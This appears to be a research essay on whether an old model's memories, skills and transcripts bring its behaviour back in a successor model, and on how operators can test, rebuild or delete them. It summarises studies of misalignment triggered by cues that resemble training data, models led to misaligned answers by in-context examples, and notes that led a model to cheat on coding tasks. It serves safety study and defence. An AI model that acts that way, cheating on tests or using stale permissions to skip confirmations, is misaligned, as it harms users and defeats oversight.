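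The new model usually reads the files. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that earlier conversations can carry over to newer models, including what users have shared about their interests, preferences and goals. Skill use is less certain, because a new model might never open a skill that its predecessor used every day, or might use it more often. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more to the system prompt than earlier models did, so wording meant to stop earlier models from underusing a tool or skill may make these two overuse it. Skill descriptions are in the system prompt, so an emphatic one could have this effect.

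### How newer models treat old instructions

The companies' migration advice is the best evidence that new models give old instructions weight, sometimes too much. In 2025, the *Prompt Migration Guide* told developers to adapt prompts fitted to earlier models' limitations, because GPT-4.1 follows instructions so closely that it may take a badly phrased one literally. OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding* warns that firm wording such as "Be THOROUGH when gathering information" can make GPT-5 overdo it, because the model already gathers a lot of context. Anthropic similarly advises developers to remove instructions telling Claude Opus 5 to verify its work, because it does this well unprompted and the instructions cause needless extra checks.

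Detailed procedures can also cause trouble. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* says older prompts often spell out every step because earlier models needed the help. With GPT-5.5, this can make answers mechanical. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* similarly says that older skills are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its output worse. Some old skills also include instructions to write out reasoning in the answer. With Fable 5, this can trigger a refusal, and if the developer has set up a fallback, the request then goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model.

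OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than earlier models and may be more sensitive to instructions in skills and files such as AGENTS.md. For example, unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill may make Astra stop work early. OpenAI strongly recommends auditing these files.

This advice comes from companies that see a lot of use, but they don't give error rates. The problems they describe are mostly delay, clutter and clumsy answers. These problems show that new models act on old text, but not whether they would act just as readily on an old permission to skip a safety check.

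### Old corrections can push the other way

The same advice also reveals a gap in the argument, because people often write an instruction to correct the opposite fault in the old model. A developer who wrote "Be THOROUGH" probably had a model that stopped searching too early. When GPT-5 follows that instruction and searches too much, it errs in the opposite direction from the old model.

Some invented figures show how this would look on the measure of direction introduced earlier. Suppose the old model checks its work in 40 per cent of cases without the instruction and the new one in 85 per cent, and that the instruction raises the new model's rate to 99 per cent. The result is

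$$\frac{99-85}{40-85} \approx -0.31.$$

It is negative, so the file has a clear effect but makes the new model less like the old one.

The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that the file preserves the behaviour the training removed. This is plausible for notes in which the old model recorded how it worked, such as the broad permissions in Liang and colleagues' experiments. It is often false for rules that people wrote to restrain the old model.

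Deleting those rules is also risky. Anthropic says that some of the strong guidance in Claude Code was there to avoid worst cases such as deleted files, and that newer models could do without many of the constraints. It saw no measurable loss on its coding evaluations after removing them. A team that trims its own files by the same standard might not notice if the model also became less careful, because failing to ask for confirmation may not lower a coding score.

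### Does alignment training prepare a model for old files?

OpenAI's advice for GPT-6 suggests that developers add a sentence to their prompts saying that the user's instructions take precedence over a skill's if the two conflict. Developers would have little need for that sentence if GPT-6 always ranked users above skills on its own. OpenAI also suggests a prompt that asks the model to name the skill file that made it stop and quote the relevant line.

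The ranking helps only in a conflict. A user who asks an agent to clear out a folder has usually said nothing about confirmation, so an old note against asking for it does not contradict the request. Anthropic advises developers to tell Fable 5 to record why a correction mattered and to delete notes that turn out to be wrong. This advice has a similar limit, because a note that a user once got tired of questions may be accurate, and then the model has no reason to delete it.

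More worryingly, alignment training may work only in situations that resemble its examples. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conditional misalignment* with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They first fine-tuned the models on insecure code, which is known to cause *emergent misalignment*, where models also give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. They then tried to repair the models with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless chat. The repaired models could look aligned on the usual questions but still give misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the insecure-code data. One such prompt only told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

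A related experiment mixed the insecure code and the harmless chat in a single round of training. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 per cent of ordinary prompts, but the rate was 25.0 per cent when prompts used the Python template. With the template, the rate was 22.3 per cent even when only a fifth of the examples were insecure code. A topic can also be the cue. After training on recipes of which a fifth were poisonous fish dishes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip.

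Old files are full of their writer's working context, such as templates, code fragments and tool names. If training has only masked a tendency, such a file might bring it out even if it contains no bad instructions and an auditor would find nothing to object to. This would be a second way for old behaviour to return, and it doesn't depend on the fifth premise.

The template can bring out the insecure-code tendency only if developers made the successor by training the old model further, because a successor with a new base never had that tendency. Dubiński and colleagues also caused the misalignment deliberately and chose cues to match the training data, whereas a real file would match only by accident. The retraining they tested as a repair did lower the rate of misaligned answers, even when the cue was present.

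### The argument that retraining changes every old file's effect

The opposing argument is that a note does nothing until a model interprets it, so the rate $p(R, m)$ depends on the reader $R$ as well as on the file $m$. Training replaces $R$, which changes the response to every possible $m$, including files from years ago. A model that has learned why confirmations matter may read "the user values speed" as a wish for shorter messages, whereas its predecessor read it as permission to delete things. On this view, developers don't need to edit old files, because good training changes how models respond to them.

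Pulipaka and colleagues found that the same stored memories can be almost harmless with one model and disruptive with another. Anthropic's cuts to Claude Code's system prompt also suggest that the same text affects models differently. The prompt used to include a rule to write no comments in code by default, because older models' comments were often wrong. Newer models judge when to comment well enough that Anthropic replaced the rule with an instruction to match the surrounding code. Much of the old text had once been necessary but made no measurable difference to the newer models' coding scores.

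The best objection is that the argument proves only that the effect of old files will change, possibly for the worse. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model yet, and on the same page says it may be more sensitive to instructions in files. These descriptions are compatible, since a model can be safer on its own and still be easier to mislead with a file.

The argument also assumes that a model still applies what it learned in training when it reads an old file. Dubiński and colleagues' repaired models are a counterexample. They behaved better in ordinary chat, but the improvement didn't fully carry over to prompts that resembled the old data. The argument doesn't apply to fixed scripts, which run the same way for every model.

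### Why the answer can differ from file to file

On the third position, both arguments are right about some files and some pairs of models. A simple formula shows how this could happen:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_R + b_R\,s_m.$$

The left side is the log-odds of the unwanted action, which rises as the action becomes more likely. On the right, $a_R$ is the reader's tendency toward the action without a file, $s_m$ is how strongly the file favours the action, and $b_R$ is how strongly files influence the reader. Suppose retraining lowers $a_R$ from −1.4 to −3.9, a large improvement in safety, while better instruction following raises $b_R$ from 1 to 2. These invented values give the following rates.

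| File | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| None ($s_m=0$) | 20% | 2% |
| Weak hint ($s_m=1$) | 40% | 13% |
| Clear preference ($s_m=2$) | 65% | 52% |
| Firm standing rule ($s_m=3$) | 83% | 89% |

The new model is ten times safer than its predecessor without a file, but riskier when both have the firmest rule. The lines cross at $s_m = 2.5$, where the new model's extra weight on the file cancels the improvement in its own tendency. A developer who tested only with empty memory would see the first row and expect the same improvement with any file.

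In real models, though, a file's strength depends on how the prompt presents it as well as on its text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, followed up a finding that a few bad examples in the context can cause emergent misalignment without any training. They took eight pieces of reckless advice on finance or extreme sports, kept the wording the same, and changed only how the prompt presented them. They then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro 35 questions unrelated to either subject. When the advice appeared as answers in a question-and-answer pattern for the model to continue, it gave misaligned answers 28.6 per cent of the time after the finance advice and 31.4 per cent after the sports advice. When the same advice appeared as documents to consult, the rates were 1.1 and 1.4 per cent.

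To find out what caused the difference, Liu and colleagues added an explicit instruction to continue in the same style. The table shows the results for the finance advice on all 64 questions.

| Presentation of the advice | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 0% | 68.0% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% | 52.3% |

The same instruction caused no misaligned answers when paired with safe advice. The effect required both the bad content and a reason to continue it, much as the models in Rodríguez Salgado's test mostly needed both a harmful log and an instruction to stay consistent.

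Whether the source of the advice mattered also depended on the model. With the instruction, Gemini followed the advice whether it came from the assistant's earlier turns or from a tool's output. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers in 35.2 per cent of cases after finance advice in the assistant's turns, but in under 2 per cent when the same words came from a tool. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between demonstrations and documents.

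This matters for old files because agent programs load them in different ways. Claude opens skills and memory notes with tools, so their text arrives as tool output, while a resumed session puts the old model's replies into the assistant's turns. A model like Grok might resist bad advice in a note but follow the same advice in a resumed session. If so, changing the agent program could change an old record's effect even if the model stayed the same. But Liu and colleagues measured answers to questions. They did not test actions, or files written by an earlier model.

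The kind of content also matters. Opus 4.8 was unaffected by reckless advice in Liu and colleagues' test, but its own notes made it cheat far more often on coding tasks in Liang and colleagues' experiments. Advice to gamble one's savings is easy to recognise as bad, whereas a note about repairing out-of-date tests is sensible where it applies and contains no obvious reason for caution. Alignment training that makes a model reject openly harmful text may therefore do little to stop it from following reasonable text where it no longer applies.

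When Liu and colleagues hid instructions in the user's message telling the model to continue the bad advice, it gave misaligned answers in 40 to 56 per cent of cases. After they added a system message marking the block containing them as untrusted evidence, the model gave none in 105 attempts in each of the four conditions. A company could mark old transcripts as untrusted in the same way, but not skills, because it wants the model to follow them.

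### GPT-4o and the attempts to keep its manner

Most of this evidence concerns behaviour that developers want to remove, but many users wanted to keep GPT-4o's behaviour. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT once, then brought it back after some paying users asked for more time and said they preferred its conversational style and warmth. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, though business customers could use it in custom assistants until April 3. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users still used it every day, but that the decision to retire it caused a revolt, partly because the newer model seemed cold.

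These users had a store of memories and conversations from the old model and a new model that could read them, which is what the argument that old behaviour will return requires. OpenAI says that background about the user carries over in the change, but "tone or style may change".

TechRadar's *ChatGPT-4o is going away on February 13* went further, suggesting that users run their favourite prompts through GPT-5.2, note where the answers differed from GPT-4o's, and add corrections such as "Do not expand unless asked". It also proposed putting a "4o compatibility prompt" in ChatGPT's custom instructions. For people who miss a retired Claude model, Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* similarly suggests turning on memory, letting the new model search their past chats, and asking it to review the conversations they most appreciated and write instructions for itself. The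 new model is then describing the old model's disposition, so the result depends on which of its predecessor's traits the new model identifies. Anthropic warns that these strategies "can only go so far".

Users' own reports are harder to interpret. In the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't*, one user describes spending two hours on GPT-5's failure to look up current information. GPT-5 drafted a memory meant to fix the problem, then reported that something had blocked it from saving the text. The user was trying to correct a fault in GPT-5 rather than recreate GPT-4o's warmth, and the memory was never saved, so its effect is unknown.

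None of these accounts includes a measurement of whether saved text made a later model more like GPT-4o. They also disagree about which traits there were to restore. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that critics found GPT-4o close to sycophantic, while TechRadar reports that people preferred it partly because the newer models were sycophantic.

OpenAI was also changing the newer models. It used feedback from GPT-4o's users to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. On January 22, 2026, it changed GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make the default personality more conversational, which shows that it expected text alone to alter a model's manner. Because of these changes, a user who found GPT-5.2 more like GPT-4o in February couldn't tell whether the cause was old memories, new training, a style setting or the new system prompt.

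A fair test would have been simple, because developers could still use GPT-4o after it left ChatGPT. Researchers could have given GPT-5.2 a user's GPT-4o memories, old transcripts or nothing, keeping the system prompt the same, and asked people to judge which unlabelled answers were most like GPT-4o's. Transcripts would probably work better than descriptions, because models in Choi and colleagues' study picked up habits from full histories, while those in the Quine Test gained nothing from reading a model's account of its own character.

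### The experiment that would decide between the arguments

Even a careful test of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 would compare two models that differ in many ways. To isolate alignment training, researchers need one model before and after a single change:

1. Start with model A, which has a measurable fault such as deleting files without asking. Train a copy to remove the fault, and call it B.
2. Give both models the same transcripts of past work, and have each write a memory store from them.
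3. Test each model with each store, and with none, on new tasks that neither store covers.
4. Count how often each model shows the fault.

With $m_A$ and $m_B$ as the two stores, the whole improvement from changing both the model and its files splits into two parts:

$$p(A,m_A)-p(B,m_B)=\big[p(A,m_A)-p(B,m_A)\big]+\big[p(B,m_A)-p(B,m_B)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of retraining with the old files still in place. The second is the further effect of rewriting the files, which is the author effect for B. Which bracket is larger depends on which argument is right, as these invented results illustrate.

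| Model and store | If old files bring the fault back | If retraining changes their effect |
|---|---|---|
| A with A's store | 70% | 70% |
| A with B's store | 25% | 66% |
| B with A's store | 65% | 12% |
| B with B's store | 10% | 10% |

The total improvement is 60 points in both columns. In the first, retraining alone provides 5 points and rewriting the notes provides 55. In the second, retraining provides 58 and rewriting the notes provides 2. A company that tested only the old model with old notes and the new model with new notes would get the same two figures in both cases, so it couldn't tell that keeping the old notes would be dangerous in the first case and nearly harmless in the second.

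Testing the old model, A, with notes written by the new model, B, shows whether those notes are safe in themselves or only safe for B. This test is easy to leave out because nobody plans to give a new model's notes to an old one. If A still shows the fault in 66 per cent of cases when it uses B's notes, B's training has mostly changed how B reads notes rather than how it writes them.

The second bracket, like any author effect, does not measure faults that both stores share. Researchers would therefore also need the runs without a store and some runs with the plain transcripts.

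Adding a third copy, trained for as long on unrelated material, would show whether further training of any kind changes how a model uses its files. Training a fourth on tasks with misleading notes in its memory would directly test whether alignment training can prepare a model to discount them. Researchers should also report results separately for facts, permissions, goals and records of past actions, since the third position predicts different results for each.

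The experiment would need far more than the eight runs per condition that Das and colleagues used. Telling a true rate of 50 per cent from one of 60 per cent takes about 385 independent runs per condition, assuming the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Those runs should draw on many separately written stores.

No one appears to have published this experiment. Among studies of memory files, Goyal and Ray's comes closest. They conclude that developers should treat an upgrade as a memory migration and test the new model on the old store, but they swapped stores between two unrelated models and scored only factual recall. Das and colleagues kept the notes fixed while changing the model, but the misaligned models that wrote the notes got their goals from prompts, and the paired models differed in much more than alignment training.

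Among studies of changes to the model, Dubiński and colleagues come closest to this experiment. Their insecure-code models before and after the harmless chat training could serve as A and B, with a short template in place of a stored file. The missing step is to have both versions write notes about the same coding projects and then give each version the other's notes.

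## How old skills and memories can be tested when the model changes

An agent's operator usually can't retrain the model to see how training changes the effect of old files. But before the new model starts work, the operator can test keeping, deleting and rebuilding those files, then choose one. Rebuilding is possible only if somebody saved the right records while the old model was in use.

### Recording where each artifact came from

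The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends saving seven details with every memory: the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote it, the supporting evidence, how the writer transformed that evidence, its confidence, and any later changes. Without these details, a later check can examine only the memory's wording, which is a poor guide to its effect. The survey also recommends separating observations from inferences. For example, a memory that a user dislikes confirmations would be marked as an inference and linked to the message it was based on.

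This takes little work for new artifacts. In a skill, for example, an operator can put the model's name and the date under the general metadata heading. For older artifacts, the date of the last change may be the only clue to which model wrote them.

It is safer for the software to record which sessions the writer had in its context than to rely only on the writer to cite its evidence. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out that these citations may cover only part of the history that supports a memory, so a valid note can look unsupported.

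Labels probably won't make the new model much safer by themselves. In Zhan and colleagues' test, naming a claim's source made forbidden actions only slightly less common. Labels mainly help the operator, who can use them to find every note a given model wrote and trace each one to the sessions it came from.

### Why a store needs its source

*MIGRO* (2026), which describes a memory system that successive models can share, includes a short proof that lost history can't be recovered. Let $F$ be the process that turns a history into a store. Suppose two histories $R_1$ and $R_2$ produce the same store, but some question has a different correct answer for each:

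$$F(R_1) = F(R_2), \qquad \text{Ans}(q, R_1) \neq \text{Ans}(q, R_2).$$

A model that has only the store and the question $q$ receives identical input in both cases, so it isn't guaranteed to answer correctly in both. In the paper's example, a user sets a project's budget at 17, then revises it to 18 and 19. If the store keeps only 19, even a much stronger model can't recover the original 17.

The same reasoning applies to permissions. One user may say "stop asking me about these test files", and another "never ask me before deleting anything". If the old model wrote "does not want to be asked before deletions" for both, its successor can't tell from the note which user meant only the test files. If it treated every such note as narrow, it would ignore what the second user wanted. In Goyal and Ray's repair test, too, rewriting notes without the history never reached the target.

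An operator who may want to rebuild therefore has to save the transcripts before the software deletes them. Storage costs little, since MIGRO needed an average of 1.9 megabytes per million-token history. Privacy is the bigger concern, because full transcripts contain much that users never asked an agent to remember.

### Carrying memory over to a new reader

MIGRO keeps exact records, each with its speaker, time and session, and selects the relevant ones only when a question arrives. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, a Phi model scored 49.73 with the memory it inherited and 49.65 after rebuilding the memory from the full history. A Mistral model scored 45.48 and 45.19, respectively. Inheriting the memory saved each model 740 processing passes. Rebuilding did not improve either score, presumably because exact records leave few choices to the model that writes them.

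These tests measured answer quality and storage, not behaviour. Exact records can also preserve the old model's replies, and a successor may imitate them, as models did with the shopping histories in Choi and colleagues' study. Each record names its speaker, so an operator could leave those replies out, but would lose whatever the old model had worked out in them.

*Rosetta Memory* rewrites the text instead. One small language model rewrites a note when an agent saves it, and another adapts the note to the model that will read it. In one example, the question is which of two films has the younger director. GPT-5.4-mini's original note gave one director's birth year and an instruction to look up the other's. The rewritten note gives both years, using evidence the agent had since found, and drops the instruction. It doesn't say which film is the answer, so the next model has to compare the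 years itself.

Models scored higher when they read unmodified notes they had written themselves than when they read another model's, by 13.7 points on one set of questions and 25.9 on another. After the notes were rewritten, this advantage disappeared and average scores roughly doubled. However, each set had only 34 questions, and the experiments measured only the accuracy of answers.

The same approach might help with permissions. Instead of "the user values speed", a note could say that the user asked for speed while deleting one script. This would probably solve only part of the problem, since even plain transcripts made most models in Liang and colleagues' experiments less safe. The system that rewrites a note can also add instructions of its own. For one Claude model, it added "Do not rely on outside facts", which was not in the saved note. The paper warns that rewriting can make incorrect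 content sound more authoritative.

### Noticing a stale note and correcting it

In *MemShift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate *detection*, which is noticing that a stored item may no longer be right, from *repair*, which is working out the correct new value. A single accuracy score combines the two. They generated a year of records for imaginary people and had a model derive 48 items about each person. Of these, 42 were facts, such as an employer's name, and six depended on the person's own definitions, such as an "important contact" being anyone with at least a certain number of recent one-off meetings.

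Let $m$ be the share of changed items that the memory fails to notice, $r$ the share of re-derived items that are right, and $a$ the share of the remaining changed items that are right anyway. Accuracy on changed items is then

$$(1-m)\,r + m\,a.$$

After the person changed a definition, a memory that detected none of the changes ($m = 1$) was right on 7.5 per cent of the affected items. Another memory detected nearly every change ($m \approx 0$), but its model, Qwen3.5-9B, re-derived only 6.7 per cent of the answers correctly. Despite the similar scores, the first memory needs a way to detect changes, while the second needs a better way to compute the answers. When an exact program did the computation, the second memory's answers were all correct.

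In three tests, a new model replaced the writer. One was the same size, one was larger and one was smaller. In each test, at least 97 per cent of the answers that were right before the change stayed right. Of the 41 items that failed, 32 depended on a personal definition.

The memory saves a key with each item so that it can detect changes. The key records how much has been added to the item's sources, the version of its definition and its writer, so a new writer causes every item to be derived again. If an operator exports the memory without its keys, the new software can't detect later changes. Repair can take many tokens. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 91.8 per cent of items with changed definitions right when it saw every relevant record, but it used up to 44,357 tokens per item.

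*MemShift* measures accuracy, not behaviour, but the difference between detecting an old note and recovering its original meaning also matters for permissions. A warning that a note is two years old helps with detection, but it doesn't show what the user originally allowed.

### Cleaning the source or the summary

One experiment on repair did measure behaviour. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) simulated 200 online discussions in two versions, one where the first agent to reply was hostile and one where it was constructive. GPT-4o-mini kept a running summary, and later agents read that summary along with the message they were answering.

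An automatic classifier scored toxicity from 0 to 1. It rated every summary as safe, but later replies scored 0.140 higher in the hostile version. Rewriting the finished summaries reduced the gap only to 0.086. Cleaning the hostile messages before the model summarised them reduced it to about 0.0005.

This favours rebuilding from a corrected history over editing old notes, though the comparison isn't quite fair because cleaning the messages also cleaned the ones agents were directly answering, while rewriting the summaries did not. Hostility is also easier for software to find and remove than a habit of skipping checks.

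### Scoring an edit for one trait

Checking only the text takes less work. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (Leshin, Shah and Timmis, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, scores edits to skills for one trait, the tendency to seek sensitive data such as passwords.

They use an embedding model, the kind of program that many memory systems use to find relevant notes. Let $\hat{e}_{\text{before}}$ and $\hat{e}_{\text{after}}$ be the lists of numbers it produces for the two versions of a skill, scaled to length 1. The edit's direction and score are

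$$\hat{d} = \frac{\hat{e}_{\text{after}} - \hat{e}_{\text{before}}}{\lVert \hat{e}_{\text{after}} - \hat{e}_{\text{before}} \rVert}, \qquad \text{score} = \hat{d}\cdot w + b.$$

Subtracting removes most of what the versions share, so one new line about passwords is still detectable in a long skill about spreadsheets. A regression on labelled edits gives $w$, the direction that best matches the trait, and the constant $b$. A positive score means the edit makes the skill's instructions more data-seeking.

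Leshin and colleagues took 63 public skills and wrote 68 altered versions that clearly raised or lowered the trait. Their embedding method predicted each edit from the other 67 and got the sign right for 91.2 per cent, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between scores and labels. A set of keyword rules got 63.2 per cent right, and GPT-5.4 got all 68 right when asked directly. The embedding method's advantages are that it is fast and always gives the same edit the same score.

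With so few edits, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 82 to 96 per cent. More importantly, every edit in the test was designed to change the trait, whereas most real edits don't affect it, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. The method also scores the text without running an agent, and it covers only one trait.

Changing the model edits no files, so the method has no difference to score. It is more useful afterwards, when the new model starts revising the old model's skills, or for reviewing a series of edits that the old model made.

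### A small test plan

To find out what the old store does to the new model, an operator has to run the model with it:

1. Copy the old store, and have the new model write a rebuilt one from the saved transcripts.
2. Prepare safety tasks that the stored permissions don't cover, such as clearing out a folder that holds the only copy of some records. Add ordinary tasks that benefit from stored knowledge.
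3. Run the new model on every task with no store, with the old store and with the rebuilt store. Keep the system prompt, tools and search program the same, and start each run from a fresh copy of the store.
4. Count unsafe actions from the log of tool calls, because an agent's messages may not mention them.

The results below are invented.

| Store given to the new model | Unsafe actions | Ordinary tasks completed |
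|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 58% |
| Old store | 41% | 84% |
| Rebuilt store | 17% | 80% |

The store effect is 38 points (41 minus 3). Rebuilding the store removes 24 of those points, lowering the unsafe rate to 17 per cent. Those 24 points are the author effect if both stores come from the same history. The other 14 remain because the new model also overreaches when it writes or reads notes. Running the new model with plain transcripts instead of notes would help separate these two causes. If its unsafe rate fell to 4 per cent, the likely problem would be the notes it writes. If the rate stayed near 17 per cent, the model would be drawing too much from the history itself.

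Rebuilding reduces useful work by 4 points here, compared with 26 for deleting everything. If the rebuilt store had produced 39 per cent unsafe actions, rebuilding would have been almost useless, and the operator would have had to remove the permissions or check each action before it runs.

Under the usual statistical assumptions, about 50 runs per condition are enough to distinguish a rate of 41 per cent from one of 17 per cent. Those runs should cover many different tasks. Distinguishing 84 per cent from 80 per cent takes more than 1,400 runs per condition. A small test can therefore reveal a serious safety problem but miss a modest loss of useful knowledge.

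Part of this testing is already automated for skills. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* describes a tool that compares results with and without a skill, or between an old version and a new one, and can use judges that don't know which is which. Anthropic recommends running the tests again on a new model. The tool reports the pass rate, time and tokens used, so an operator who cares about safety has to write safety tests.

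### Finding the artifact responsible

If the old store does harm, the next step is to find which files cause it. In *Before the Next Rollout*, Wang, Gai and colleagues (2026) measure a skill's value as the success rate with the skill minus the rate with a control text that lacks its specific guidance. When they trained Qwen3.5-4B further and kept the skills fixed, between 32.0 and 54.5 per cent of the skills they evaluated lost value, depending on the benchmark.

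Random error would also make about half of the skills appear to decline. But a separate signal helped predict which ones did, so some of the change is probably real. The signal combines how training changed a skill's influence on the model's word choice with whether training rewarded that change. On average, 3.3 of the five skills it ranked as most at risk had declined, compared with about 2.1 of five skills chosen at random.

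This ranking saves many test runs, but it needs both versions of the model and data from its training, which customers of a closed model don't have. It also covers only task success. An operator could apply the same subtraction to unsafe actions, but testing one artifact at a time would miss harm that arises only when several notes are in the context together.

### Deleting, rebuilding or keeping

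Deleting the whole store removes its effect completely and needs no history, but the loss in performance can be large. In *SkillCommit* (2026), skills written by two other models raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by averages of 26.3 and 20.8 percentage points across four tasks. Deletion also doesn't stop the new model from later writing equally careless notes.

Selective deletion preserves more of what an agent has learned. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents learned to build towers in a simulated world that started with enough blocks for two towers. One agent had noted that throwing a rock hard enough produced more blocks. After the researchers erased every mention of this technique from its memory, it built an average of two towers instead of six, and its scores on three other goals didn't change. A result from one agent is weak evidence, but it suggests that an operator can remove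 one practice without damaging the others, provided they find every mention of it.

Some old skills are worth removing. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) reports that an unfiltered library lowered GPT-5.1's success on hard app-based tasks from 52.5 to 49.9 per cent. On a different set of tasks, filtering the same library raised the model's success from 67.3 to 77.4 per cent. *The Regression Tax* (2026) recommends counting the failures a library fixes separately from the successes it breaks, because a mostly useful skill may still break a few. It also notes that a skill's description can change behaviour even if the agent never opens the skill, so an operator who wants to stop a skill from affecting the agent should uninstall it.

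Anthropic distinguishes between two kinds of skill, which can help a team decide what to keep. Some help a model do something it can't yet do reliably, and a better model may no longer need them. Others record how a team wants its work done, which a new model can't work out for itself. It's worth putting more effort into preserving the second kind, which the team can check against its actual practice.

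Rebuilding from saved transcripts makes most sense for permissions and preferences, which the old model may have recorded more broadly than the user stated them. Rebuilding uses tokens, and if the transcripts are gone, the operator can instead delete the broadest permissions and let the new model ask again, though users will have to answer a few extra questions. Plain facts are usually safe to keep, because another model's version is unlikely to be safer and may leave some out.
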